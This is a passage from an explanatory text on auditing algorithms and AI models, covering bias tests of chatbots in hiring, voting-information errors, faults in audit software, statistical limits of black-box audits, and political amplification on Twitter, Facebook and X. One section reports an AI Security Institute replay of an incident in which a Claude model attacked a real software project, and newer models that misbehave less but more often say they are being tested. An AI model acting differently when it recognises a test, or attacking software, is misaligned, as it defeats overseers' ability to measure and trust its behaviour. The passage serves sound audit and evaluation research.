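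Keita and colleagues changed the title, the pronouns and some of the wording as well as the name. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Employers may pay technical leads more, so gender might not explain the whole gap. The researchers therefore tested 300 résumés with identical descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but for only one of four in the role of a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

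Their comparisons by race have a further problem. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models named the intended group at least 98.5 percent of the time for Black applicants. For white applicants they did so only 8 percent of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The researchers were therefore closer to comparing applicants who had a recognisable ethnic background with applicants who didn't.

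Not every names-only test finds a gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching from ranking applicants to rating them changed the results about as much as changing their demographic group did. The replication conflicts with Gao and colleagues' findings only if it had enough statistical power to detect gaps of 1 or 2 points.

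### Adding a realistic context

A test with a simple prompt may also miss a bias that appears in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models résumés with a short instruction to screen applicants and a warning against discrimination. The racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points.

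These details had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they were probably not the cause.

The experiment used real résumés from information technology but left out detailed job descriptions, so the results may not apply to a complete hiring system. They still show that passing a simple test doesn't guarantee a model will treat applicants equally in use. This also limits what can be concluded from Gao and colleagues' results for newer models, because their prompts gave only the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date.

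Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. Auditors therefore have to compare the model's decisions, because an explanation that omits race and gender is not evidence that they had no effect.

### Developer interface or consumer product

Most of these studies used APIs, which often let auditors choose a version of the model by date but may give different answers from the public product.

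This difference caused a dispute before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots and AI search products on real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter about, for example, a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

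Questions about election rules are easier to grade than questions about political opinions, because the official rules provide the correct answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected because part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, given how much websites and APIs differed in the study of shopping questions. The reply answers it only if the web test was large enough. Suppose Claude is wrong on 20 of 60 questions through the API and 15 of 60 on the website. The difference of 8 percentage points is not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −8 to 25 points, so the website could still be much more accurate. Auditors could settle the matter by asking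 both interfaces the same questions at the same time and publishing the two error rates with their confidence intervals.

NPR tested five chatbots, and four of them produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The test shows that users can obtain such lists, but not how often chatbots recommend candidates in response to ordinary questions.

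### When a model recognises a test

A model may also respond differently because the prompt looks like a test. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe who was likely posing their survey questions, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a related problem when it replayed a test in which one of Anthropic's models had attacked a real software project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested.

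An invented example shows why this makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20 percent of runs when they don't recognise a test and in 5 percent when they do. The older one recognises 20 percent of tests and the newer one 80 percent:

older model: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

newer model: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

The measured rate has halved, although both models would misbehave equally often in real use.

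An auditor can check whether an artificial setting changes a model's behaviour by creating a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each task and assigning them at random. A difference in results shows that the setting matters, but if there is none, the model may have recognised both versions as tests. This method is better than comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, just as Claude's explanations left out race, and the remaining runs may involve easier or harder situations. A separate problem is that an operator could deliberately make its system answer auditors differently.

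### Five faults in the auditor's own software

Auditors often alter a standard set of test questions, called a *benchmark*, to check whether a model's score changes when it should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, did this with five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and documented the mistakes in their own software. They found five kinds:

| Fault | What happened | What a reader would wrongly believe |
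|---|---|---|
| A change never reaches the model | The program relabelled the answer options, but on two benchmarks the scoring program kept using the old prompts | The model is unaffected by labels |
| The program misreads answers | It could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | The model knows little |
| The scoring does not match the benchmark | It counted a preference for stereotypical sentences as correct, which gave a score of 99 percent | The model is almost free of stereotypes |
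| The analysis breaks up pairs | It resampled original and altered questions separately when estimating uncertainty | The result is more or less certain than it really is |
| The measure does not suit the benchmark | It rewarded large changes on a test where a fair model's answers should stay the same | A fair model has failed, or the benchmark is faulty |

The last fault, mistaking a model's failure to understand for fairness, is the hardest to fix by programming. On BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, one model's score did not change when the researchers changed the people described. The model may have been fair, or it may not have understood the questions, since it answered only 34 percent of them correctly with three options to choose from, barely better than guessing.

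The researchers introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault. The new program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most probable next words. When neither was there, it gave both the same score and chose the more common category. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the stored probabilities.

One paper proposes six checks before anyone relies on a prompt test, including whether each change reached the model, whether the program could read at least 95 percent of answers and whether the model did better than guessing. None of the paper's ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six. None could have, because two of the checks had not been fully put into practice, so the result doesn't mean that all five benchmarks are bad. The study is too small to show how common the faults these checks are meant to catch are, but it shows that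 each can produce a believable number.

### Checking automated grading

Classifying free-text answers can introduce further errors. For its neutral questions alone, IssueBench collected about a million answers per model, too many for people to read. It used a language model, Llama-3.1 70B, to grade them, and checked the grader's labels against human labels for 500 answers. The grader's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77. Most mistakes confused "only positive" with "mostly positive", or the negative equivalents, and merging these categories raised the score to 0.88. The grader is accurate enough to tell support from opposition, but less accurate on finer distinctions. It was also one of the eight models under test, so a second grader would have been a useful check.

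A grader's errors are most harmful when they differ between the compared groups, as with the unmatched restaurant names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested for this with pairs of texts that differed only in a person's name. If the auditors of the salary chatbot had a model rate how encouraging each answer was, the rating could depend on whether the answer addressed Emily or Lakisha. The auditors can remove the names before grading.

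Models are also imperfect substitutes for people when auditors choose the names. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), ten volunteers rated 30 names that the researchers had first tested on models. The volunteers confirmed that the names suggested the intended groups, but one unwanted association was weaker in their ratings than in the tests on models.

Even if people check 100 graded answers from each group and find no mistakes, the true error rate in either group could still be about 3 percent. Errors at that rate could account for a gap of 2 percentage points between the groups, but not a gap of 20.

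### A protocol for prompt tests

The auditors of the salary chatbot could proceed as follows:

1. Test the product that applicants use. If its website allows too few requests, use the API for the main test and send a random sample of the same prompts to the website on the same day.
2. Collect at least 20 wordings from real requests. Vary the occupation and the other details that applicants mention, and don't force an answer that the chatbot would normally avoid.
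3. Prepare each prompt in versions that differ only in the applicant's name, using many names per group. Add pairs with two names from the same group to measure noise.
4. Send each version at least five times, and all versions of a prompt within minutes of each other in random order. Use a pilot run to decide whether to add wordings or repetitions.
5. Record the date, time, product, model version, settings and location, and store each prompt as the system received it, along with the full answer. Repeat a fixed set of prompts every day to detect updates. If the model changes, compare the gaps measured within each version, because *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) warns that absolute levels drift between versions.
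6. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each group.
7. Have two people independently label a random sample from each group without seeing the names or the automated labels. Report how often they disagree with each other and with the grader, and enlarge the sample if the grader's possible error is as large as the gap.
8. State the product, version, dates and kinds of prompt in the main finding, and don't treat repeated answers to one wording as independent.

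## What queries alone can and cannot prove

The auditors of the salary chatbot could follow that protocol exactly, find no gap between women and men, and still not know whether the chatbot treats the two groups alike. Every black-box audit has this limit, because the auditor sees only the answers to the questions asked. Different mechanisms can also produce the same answers, and an operator can answer auditors differently from users.

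### Why a fault is easier to prove than its absence

One bad answer can disprove a claim about all answers, as with the flight-search site that listed a more expensive flight above a cheaper one. To confirm such a claim, the auditor would have to try every possible input. A system with only 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion (2³⁰) combinations, and testing them all at ten queries a second would take more than three years. Le Merrer and colleagues note that auditors typically have a budget of a few hundred queries, while a single input to an image classifier may have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each.

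A single answer can prove that a system broke a rule only if the rule is precise. For example, a program can check whether a site shows advertisements to users with a stated age below nine, but it can't check whether the site follows a ban on recommending "shocking" videos to them until someone defines "shocking".

Most findings about bias concern averages, so even evidence of bias could be a false alarm. Still, an audit can provide strong evidence that a gap exists, but it can't prove that there is none. With enough data, the whole confidence interval for a real gap will lie above zero, but no amount of sampling can shrink the interval to exactly zero. Narrowing it also takes many queries. If about half of each group gets a positive answer, the auditor needs about 770 independent queries per group to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points, and about 19,200 to measure it to within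 1 point.

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result still limits how common violations can be. Let p be the share of decisions that break a rule. The chance that N random queries all come back clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 queries that reveal no violations, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the system makes ten million decisions a day, there could still be about 30,000 violations daily.

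| Clean queries | Upper limit for the violation rate | Violations this allows in ten million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

If the true rate of a problem were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 37 percent of audits with 1,000 queries would find nothing. When an audit of N queries finds nothing, 1/N is therefore too optimistic as a 95 percent limit on the rate, although Le Merrer and colleagues write that such a result typically means a rate below 1/N.

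Whether a clean result is enough depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law tolerates violations in up to 1 percent of decisions, and 100 queries find no violations. If the law presumes that the operator complies, the audit gives no reason to reject that presumption. If the operator has to prove compliance, 100 clean queries are too few, because the violation rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and the operator would need 299.

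A low upper limit on the overall violation rate can also hide a total failure for a small group. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects every applicant with a certain disability, and one applicant in 500 has it. About 14 percent of audits with 1,000 random queries would include no such applicant and so find no violation. An auditor concerned about a particular group should therefore sample it separately.

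The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The auditor draws the queries independently and at random from real use. If the auditor's source covers only 95 percent of real use, the 1,000 clean queries reveal nothing about the other 5 percent. The overall rate could then be as high as 5.3 percent.
- The system stays the same. If the operator replaces the model halfway through, only 500 of the queries concern the current version, and its limit is 0.6 percent.
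- The operator does not treat the auditor differently from other users.

Theoretical work on fairness audits often assumes that the auditor knows how users' characteristics are distributed and what type of model the operator uses (Le Merrer, 2024, *Algorithmic audits of AIs*). Auditors of commercial platforms rarely know either.

### The same outputs from different causes

Suppose an insurer charges more in some postcodes. Its program might contain a list of surcharges by postcode, or it might look up each area's theft rate in a database. If both versions would give the same quote for every customer today, no query can distinguish them. The difference matters to customers in an area where theft is falling, because only the database version would lower their price.

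If two possible mechanisms would give different outputs for some input, the auditor can submit that input and rule one of them out. Here the two versions would give different outputs if the theft rate changed, but the auditor can't change it. Hidden inputs therefore make causes harder to identify, because the auditor can't vary them to test which mechanism is in use.

Variables that auditors can't see can make a correctly measured effect misleading. Suppose a job site secretly estimates how serious each applicant is. Among applicants with a low estimate, the jobs it recommends to women pay 600 euros a year less than those it recommends to men. Among applicants with a high estimate, women's jobs pay 200 euros more. If the auditors' new profiles all get a low estimate, they will find a gap of 600 euros against women. But if 90 percent of real applicants have a high estimate, the average gap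 is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 600, or 120 euros in women's favour.

Outputs can narrow down the possible causes of a system's behavior, as in a study of "shadow banning" on Twitter that Le Merrer describes. A platform shadow-bans users when it makes them harder to find without telling them. The researchers tested about 2.5 million accounts and found that 2.34 percent of randomly chosen users were affected. The affected accounts were clustered, whereas a bug that struck users at random would have spread them fairly evenly. Around one user, 45.4 percent of 703 connected accounts were affected, which would be practically impossible if a random bug were the cause.

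A model in which bans spread between accounts that interact fitted the data far better than one in which bans were random. Le Merrer points out that this doesn't make the model right. Twitter could, for example, have restricted accounts for their behaviour, and the bans would still cluster because people who behave alike often interact. The audit is therefore strong evidence against a random bug, but it does not identify Twitter's rule.

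Cen and Alur add that black-box audits cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

### Why one user cannot detect a false explanation

When the outputs do not reveal the cause, a single explanation from the operator proves little, as Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) show in *The Bouncer Problem*. They compare the operator to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their shoes.

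In their example, a club admits disguised guests under 60 and rejects those 60 or older. The club tells a disguised 62-year-old that it doesn't admit people in disguise. This explanation fits the guest and the decision but leaves out age. To discover that the stated rule is false, the guest would need to see the club admit a disguised 49-year-old.

In the general case, a person has permitted features, x, and forbidden ones, such as age. A dishonest operator uses both to reach a decision y, then invents a rule that uses only x and also gives y for this person, and presents that rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on x give y for this person, because every rule that gives "no" has an opposite that gives "yes". Someone who sees only one decision and one explanation therefore can't tell whether the operator is lying.

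If a provider falsely claims to use only permitted features, two people who share those features but get different decisions can expose the lie. Such a pair exists whenever the decision rule depends on a forbidden feature, and only then, but it can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks to predict credit risk from data on 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. When they replaced all four with those of another customer, 4.25 percent of decisions changed. Replacing only sex and status changed 0.27 percent.

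At these rates, a tester would need about 110 pairs to have a 99 percent chance of finding a contradiction when all four features vary, and about 1,700 when only sex and status vary. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for 99 percent confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9 percent. The numbers are high partly because the networks relied little on the forbidden features, so a tester would need fewer pairs to catch a system that discriminated more strongly.

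The method also assumes that the tester can see every permitted feature and that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. If a lender uses a payment history that the tester can't see, two applicants who look identical to the tester may get different decisions for a lawful reason.

### When the operator changes the model after the audit

A company can pass an audit honestly and then install a different model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how many queries an auditor needs for the result to remain valid after such a change. They assume that the new model must give the same answers to the audit's queries as the old one, because the auditor could repeat those queries and notice a difference.

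Estimating the gap between two groups' approval rates to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² random queries, or about 10,000 for an error of 1 percentage point. Suppose a lender has 20,000 possible applicants in one group, and the auditor queries 10,000 of them. The estimate is accurate at the time of the audit, but the lender can later change its decisions on the other 10,000, which can move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

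The auditor can use fewer queries if they know what type of model the lender uses. A linear model adds up weighted features, so its outputs for some applicants limit its possible outputs for others. Under favourable conditions, an auditor could learn such a model with on the order of d × ln(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the error. With ten features and an error of 1 percentage point, that is about 46 queries, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough size of the difference.

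This advantage disappears if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no strategy for choosing queries can then beat random sampling. The range of gaps that the company could still produce after the audit is

range = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

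The gap in approval rates between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose the auditor queries 10 percent of each group and finds equal approval rates. The company could later introduce a gap of up to 90 percentage points in either direction without changing any answer the auditor has seen, so the possible gaps span a range of 1.8. In experiments on two larger datasets, simple models such as linear ones left little room for manipulation. On two of the three datasets tested, some flexible models left nearly the maximum room.

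Choosing the right cases to check reduces the danger but does not remove it. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could still widen the gap in approval rates if the auditor knows which decisions the company would most like to change. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the company approves 600 in the favoured group and 500 in the other. It could widen the gap by approving the 400 rejected people in the favoured group and rejecting the 500 approved people in the other, a total of 900 changes. If the auditor checks 300 of these cases, the company can still change the other 600, which would widen the gap by 600/1,000, or 60 percentage points.

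These results describe the worst case. A lender would have little reason to reverse hundreds of decisions just to widen a gap, because it would lose good customers and attract complaints. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, ordinary models also allowed smaller changes than the theory allows. The results are still a strong argument against certifying a system based on one audit. An auditor who returns later with new queries tests the model in use at that time.

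### When auditors get different answers from users

An operator can also leave its model unchanged and falsify the answers it gives an auditor. This can take surprisingly little effort. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the minimum number of answers that the operator has to change:

changed answers = gap to hide × number of queries in the smaller group

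With 400 queries split equally between two groups, hiding a gap of 1 percentage point requires changing two answers (0.01 × 200), and hiding a gap of 10 points requires changing 20.

The auditor can mix in queries whose true answers are already known, for instance because an ordinary user has received them. If the operator can't recognise these control queries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

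P(detection) = 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

where m of the n answers are false and the auditor knows k of the true answers. With 50 control queries, the auditor has a 92 percent chance of detecting 20 false answers among 400, but only a 22 percent chance of detecting two. Small manipulations are therefore the hardest to catch, although they matter most when a system is close to the legal limit.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose making the operator answer many more queries than the auditor will use. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers with a cryptographic method that hides from the operator which ones were selected. To lower the gap by 1 point across a set of 40,000 queries split equally between the groups, the operator would have to change 200 answers instead of two. The method doesn't hide the audit itself, so the operator could still use a different model for the whole set. The auditor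 needs known answers to detect this, and the legal power to make the operator take part.

An auditor without known answers from the system itself could compare the system's answers with correct ones from another source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach fails if the operator knows which labelled data the auditor will use, because the operator can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. So the auditor has to keep that data secret.

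Even secret data may not be enough, because honest models also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor tolerates errors in 20 percent of 1,000 answers, and the honest model would get 15 percent wrong. The operator can add 50 errors and stay within the limit. Putting them all in one group of 500 can change that group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. In experiments on employment data and photographs of celebrities, operators could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. With up to 5,000 labelled examples, the auditor could prevent concealment in only one of four settings, recognising smiles. Honest models made few mistakes on that task because it was easy, so false answers were easier to detect.

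The best-known case of special treatment during a test comes from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while a test was running. The cars polluted far more on the road.

More recently, Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of Facebook and Instagram advertisements for scams. Reuters (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find these scams, then repeated those searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff eventually found no scams for four days in a row, and Meta later used the approach in other countries.

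Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Unlike in Volkswagen's case, the searches returned true answers, but they no longer gave a fair picture of all advertisements. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' search terms find 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 clears the search results but removes only 10 percent of the scams. Japan did not introduce the strict checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, although the report doesn't establish that the cleaner searches were the reason.

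### Checks that make deception harder

Unannounced queries from ordinary-looking accounts give the operator less chance to prepare. But regulators may have to announce an audit in advance, and operators may recognise automated accounts or train models that can detect when they are being tested. Le Merrer warns that auditors who use bots have no proof that the platform isn't showing them a special version.

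Auditors can also change their queries. In the advertising case, a regulator could pick new search terms at random shortly before each search and compare the results with those for the familiar terms. If comparable new terms brought up many more scams, that would suggest someone had selectively cleaned up the familiar searches.

An auditor can also compare answers from the official interface with those that users receive, but this uses up part of the query budget. Suppose an auditor with 1,000 queries sends 800 through the official interface and repeats 200 of them from ordinary accounts. Each false answer from the official interface has a three-in-four chance of not being repeated. Ten false answers, which could hide a gap of 2.5 percentage points, would all go undetected about one time in 18. If the auditor instead sends 600 queries and repeats 400, even three false answers, enough to hide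 1 point, would all go undetected less than 4 percent of the time. But with fewer queries to measure the gap, the margin of error grows from about 7 points to 8. Le Merrer describes the same trade-off between measuring a gap accurately and detecting inconsistent answers.

A discrepancy alone does not prove deception, because noise or a difference in models can also cause one, as in the study of shopping questions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation that Meta conducted with independent scientists. The study drew criticism because the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during it. This difference could make the results unrepresentative even if no one meant to mislead the scientists.

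If the operator can recognise even the auditor's ordinary-looking accounts, repeating queries from them won't reveal the false answers. Data donated by real users may still reveal them, because the operator would have to change what those users see to falsify it. However, the donors may not be representative of all users.

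## How external findings compare with evidence from inside

Unlike outsiders, an operator can keep a random group of users away from an algorithm for years, record everything those users see and inspect the code. Political content on Twitter (now X) and Facebook is a good test of what such access adds, because insiders and outsiders have both studied it.

### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced personalised timelines in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of its users on a chronological timeline. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had personalised timelines. The team included Twitter employees and a paid consultant. For any set of tweets, such as those by one party's members of parliament, they calculated

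amplification = (share of the personalised group that saw a tweet from the set / share of the chronological group that did) − 1

At 0 percent amplification, both groups were equally likely to see such a tweet, and at 100 percent, the personalised group was twice as likely. Between April and August 2020, the main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. The difference was not significant in Germany. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than moderate ones.

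However, the researchers found no significant link between an individual politician's party and that politician's amplification. Both results can be true, because a party's figure counts each person once, even if they saw tweets from several of its politicians. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and personalisation raises every politician's audience from 100 people to 150. In the chronological group, party A's politicians reach different people, so the party reaches 200. Party B's politicians have 50 people in common, so it reaches 150. In the personalised group, 60 people see both politicians of each party, so each party reaches 240. Party A's amplification is therefore 20 percent and party B's is 60 percent, although every politician's audience grew by 50 percent.

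Researchers with inside access still faced the usual problems of an experiment. Users with chronological timelines saw tweets that other people had discovered through personalisation and shared, which Huszár and colleagues expected to make the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing, partly because of the experiment. The researchers also could not explain why the right gained more.

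### The same question from outside

Several outside audits have also found a tilt to the right. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a sock-puppet audit by Duskin and colleagues that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X around the 2024 American election (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid several hundred real users to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

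| Study | Access | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Inside, random control group | 2020 | Higher amplification for the mainstream right in six of seven countries |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Outside, real users' feeds | 2023 | Conservative posts 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts 3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Outside, sock puppets | 2024 | Right-leaning selection for new accounts that followed nobody |
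| Morosini and colleagues | Outside, accounts run by a language model | 2024 | Right-leaning posts 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, no significant difference for left-leaning posts |

These methods have different weaknesses, so errors in all of them are unlikely to have pointed the same way. The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because Twitter's study counted people reached and the others mostly counted posts. Elon Musk also bought the company and changed the algorithm in between. The result from Ye and colleagues is the weakest evidence of favouritism, because nobody knows what a neutral feed for a new account would contain. If the most popular accounts at the time leaned right, a ranking by popularity alone would produce the same result.

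The outside studies also help show whether the tilt arose only because Twitter's ranking favoured each user's own side. Twitter's published figures left this open because they pooled all users in a country, and the simulation of French political Twitter suggested that such a ranking can raise one side's total. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found high amplification of friends from the user's own community, and Ye and colleagues' partisan puppets saw more of their own side. But Gauthier and colleagues analysed users by party and found that, among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2 and 52.4 percent. Because the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share even among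 Democrats, a preference for each user's own side could not fully explain the tilt in 2023.

### Facebook during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

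*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, some of them designed to make untrustworthy news less visible. The comparison group therefore had an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the experiment, and the paper on the experiment did not report this. Many readers of that paper concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation.

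Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from 3 November 2020. That period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and users' viewing was spread evenly over the experiment, the changes lowered the algorithmic feed's average share by about 13 percent. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 68 untrustworthy items (59.1/0.87) for every 100 in the chronological feed, and the gap would have been about 32 percent instead of 40.9.

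On these figures, the criticism weakens the finding but does not reverse it. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and other events around the election may have affected what people viewed. Nobody outside Meta can do much better, since the company has not published the timing and effects of most of the changes. The researchers had preregistered their plan, but this did not help because platforms do not register changes to their algorithms.

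Facebook had publicly announced a change to its algorithm, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed it, according to Courthouse News. Inside access therefore did not protect the study from a change in the system halfway through, an execution error that outside auditors also risk.

A later study from the same project measured exposure across 231 million American Facebook accounts. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, summarises the results. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw, but 23 percent of accounts received nearly 80 percent of such content. Outside researchers found a similar pattern on YouTube, where a small minority did most of the viewing of extremist channels. The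 project's researchers also removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers, and none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed measurably.

The study relied on Meta's own fact-checking programme to identify untrustworthy sources. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, and everything they missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. The low average is therefore reliable only for sources that the fact-checkers had caught. An outside auditor could use a different standard, as Bagchi and colleagues did with independent ratings of news sites, but could not observe 231 million accounts.

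### Switching an algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm did change political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's cooperation, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

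About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25.2 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed the combined measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift caused by switching the algorithm on. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

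The researchers suggest that people began following conservative activists after the algorithm showed them those accounts, and that they keep seeing the activists' posts if they later switch the algorithm off. Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithm they had already been using, so their result matches the half of the X experiment in which people switched the algorithm off. It is good evidence that a three-month break has little effect on attitudes, but it cannot show how years of earlier use affected them.

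The two switches on X may have had different effects partly because users who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the result, but personality could still play a role. Because the study was independent of X, the researchers had to rely mostly on participants' own reports that they had kept to their assigned feed, and the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

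*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may also change what people choose to post. Neither experiment could detect this more indirect effect, and even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss it, because changing some users' feeds leaves the supply of posts almost untouched.

### The code that X published

X first published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a large update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated version. The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. They therefore started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, ignoring any code that the current system never calls. They sorted the components into four classes:

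| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The main ranking process drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | The weights given to likes, replies and other reactions |
| Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what it returns | The ranking model, and labels from X's language model Grok |
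| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The model that ranks posts predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways. The code then calculates

score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the reaction

The published code sets all 30 weights to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. Without them, an auditor can't tell which of two posts would rank higher. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4 percent and 3 percent. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as documentation from 2023 indicated, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so B ranks higher.

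Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where code in use depends on something that X did not publish. Three questions remained open:

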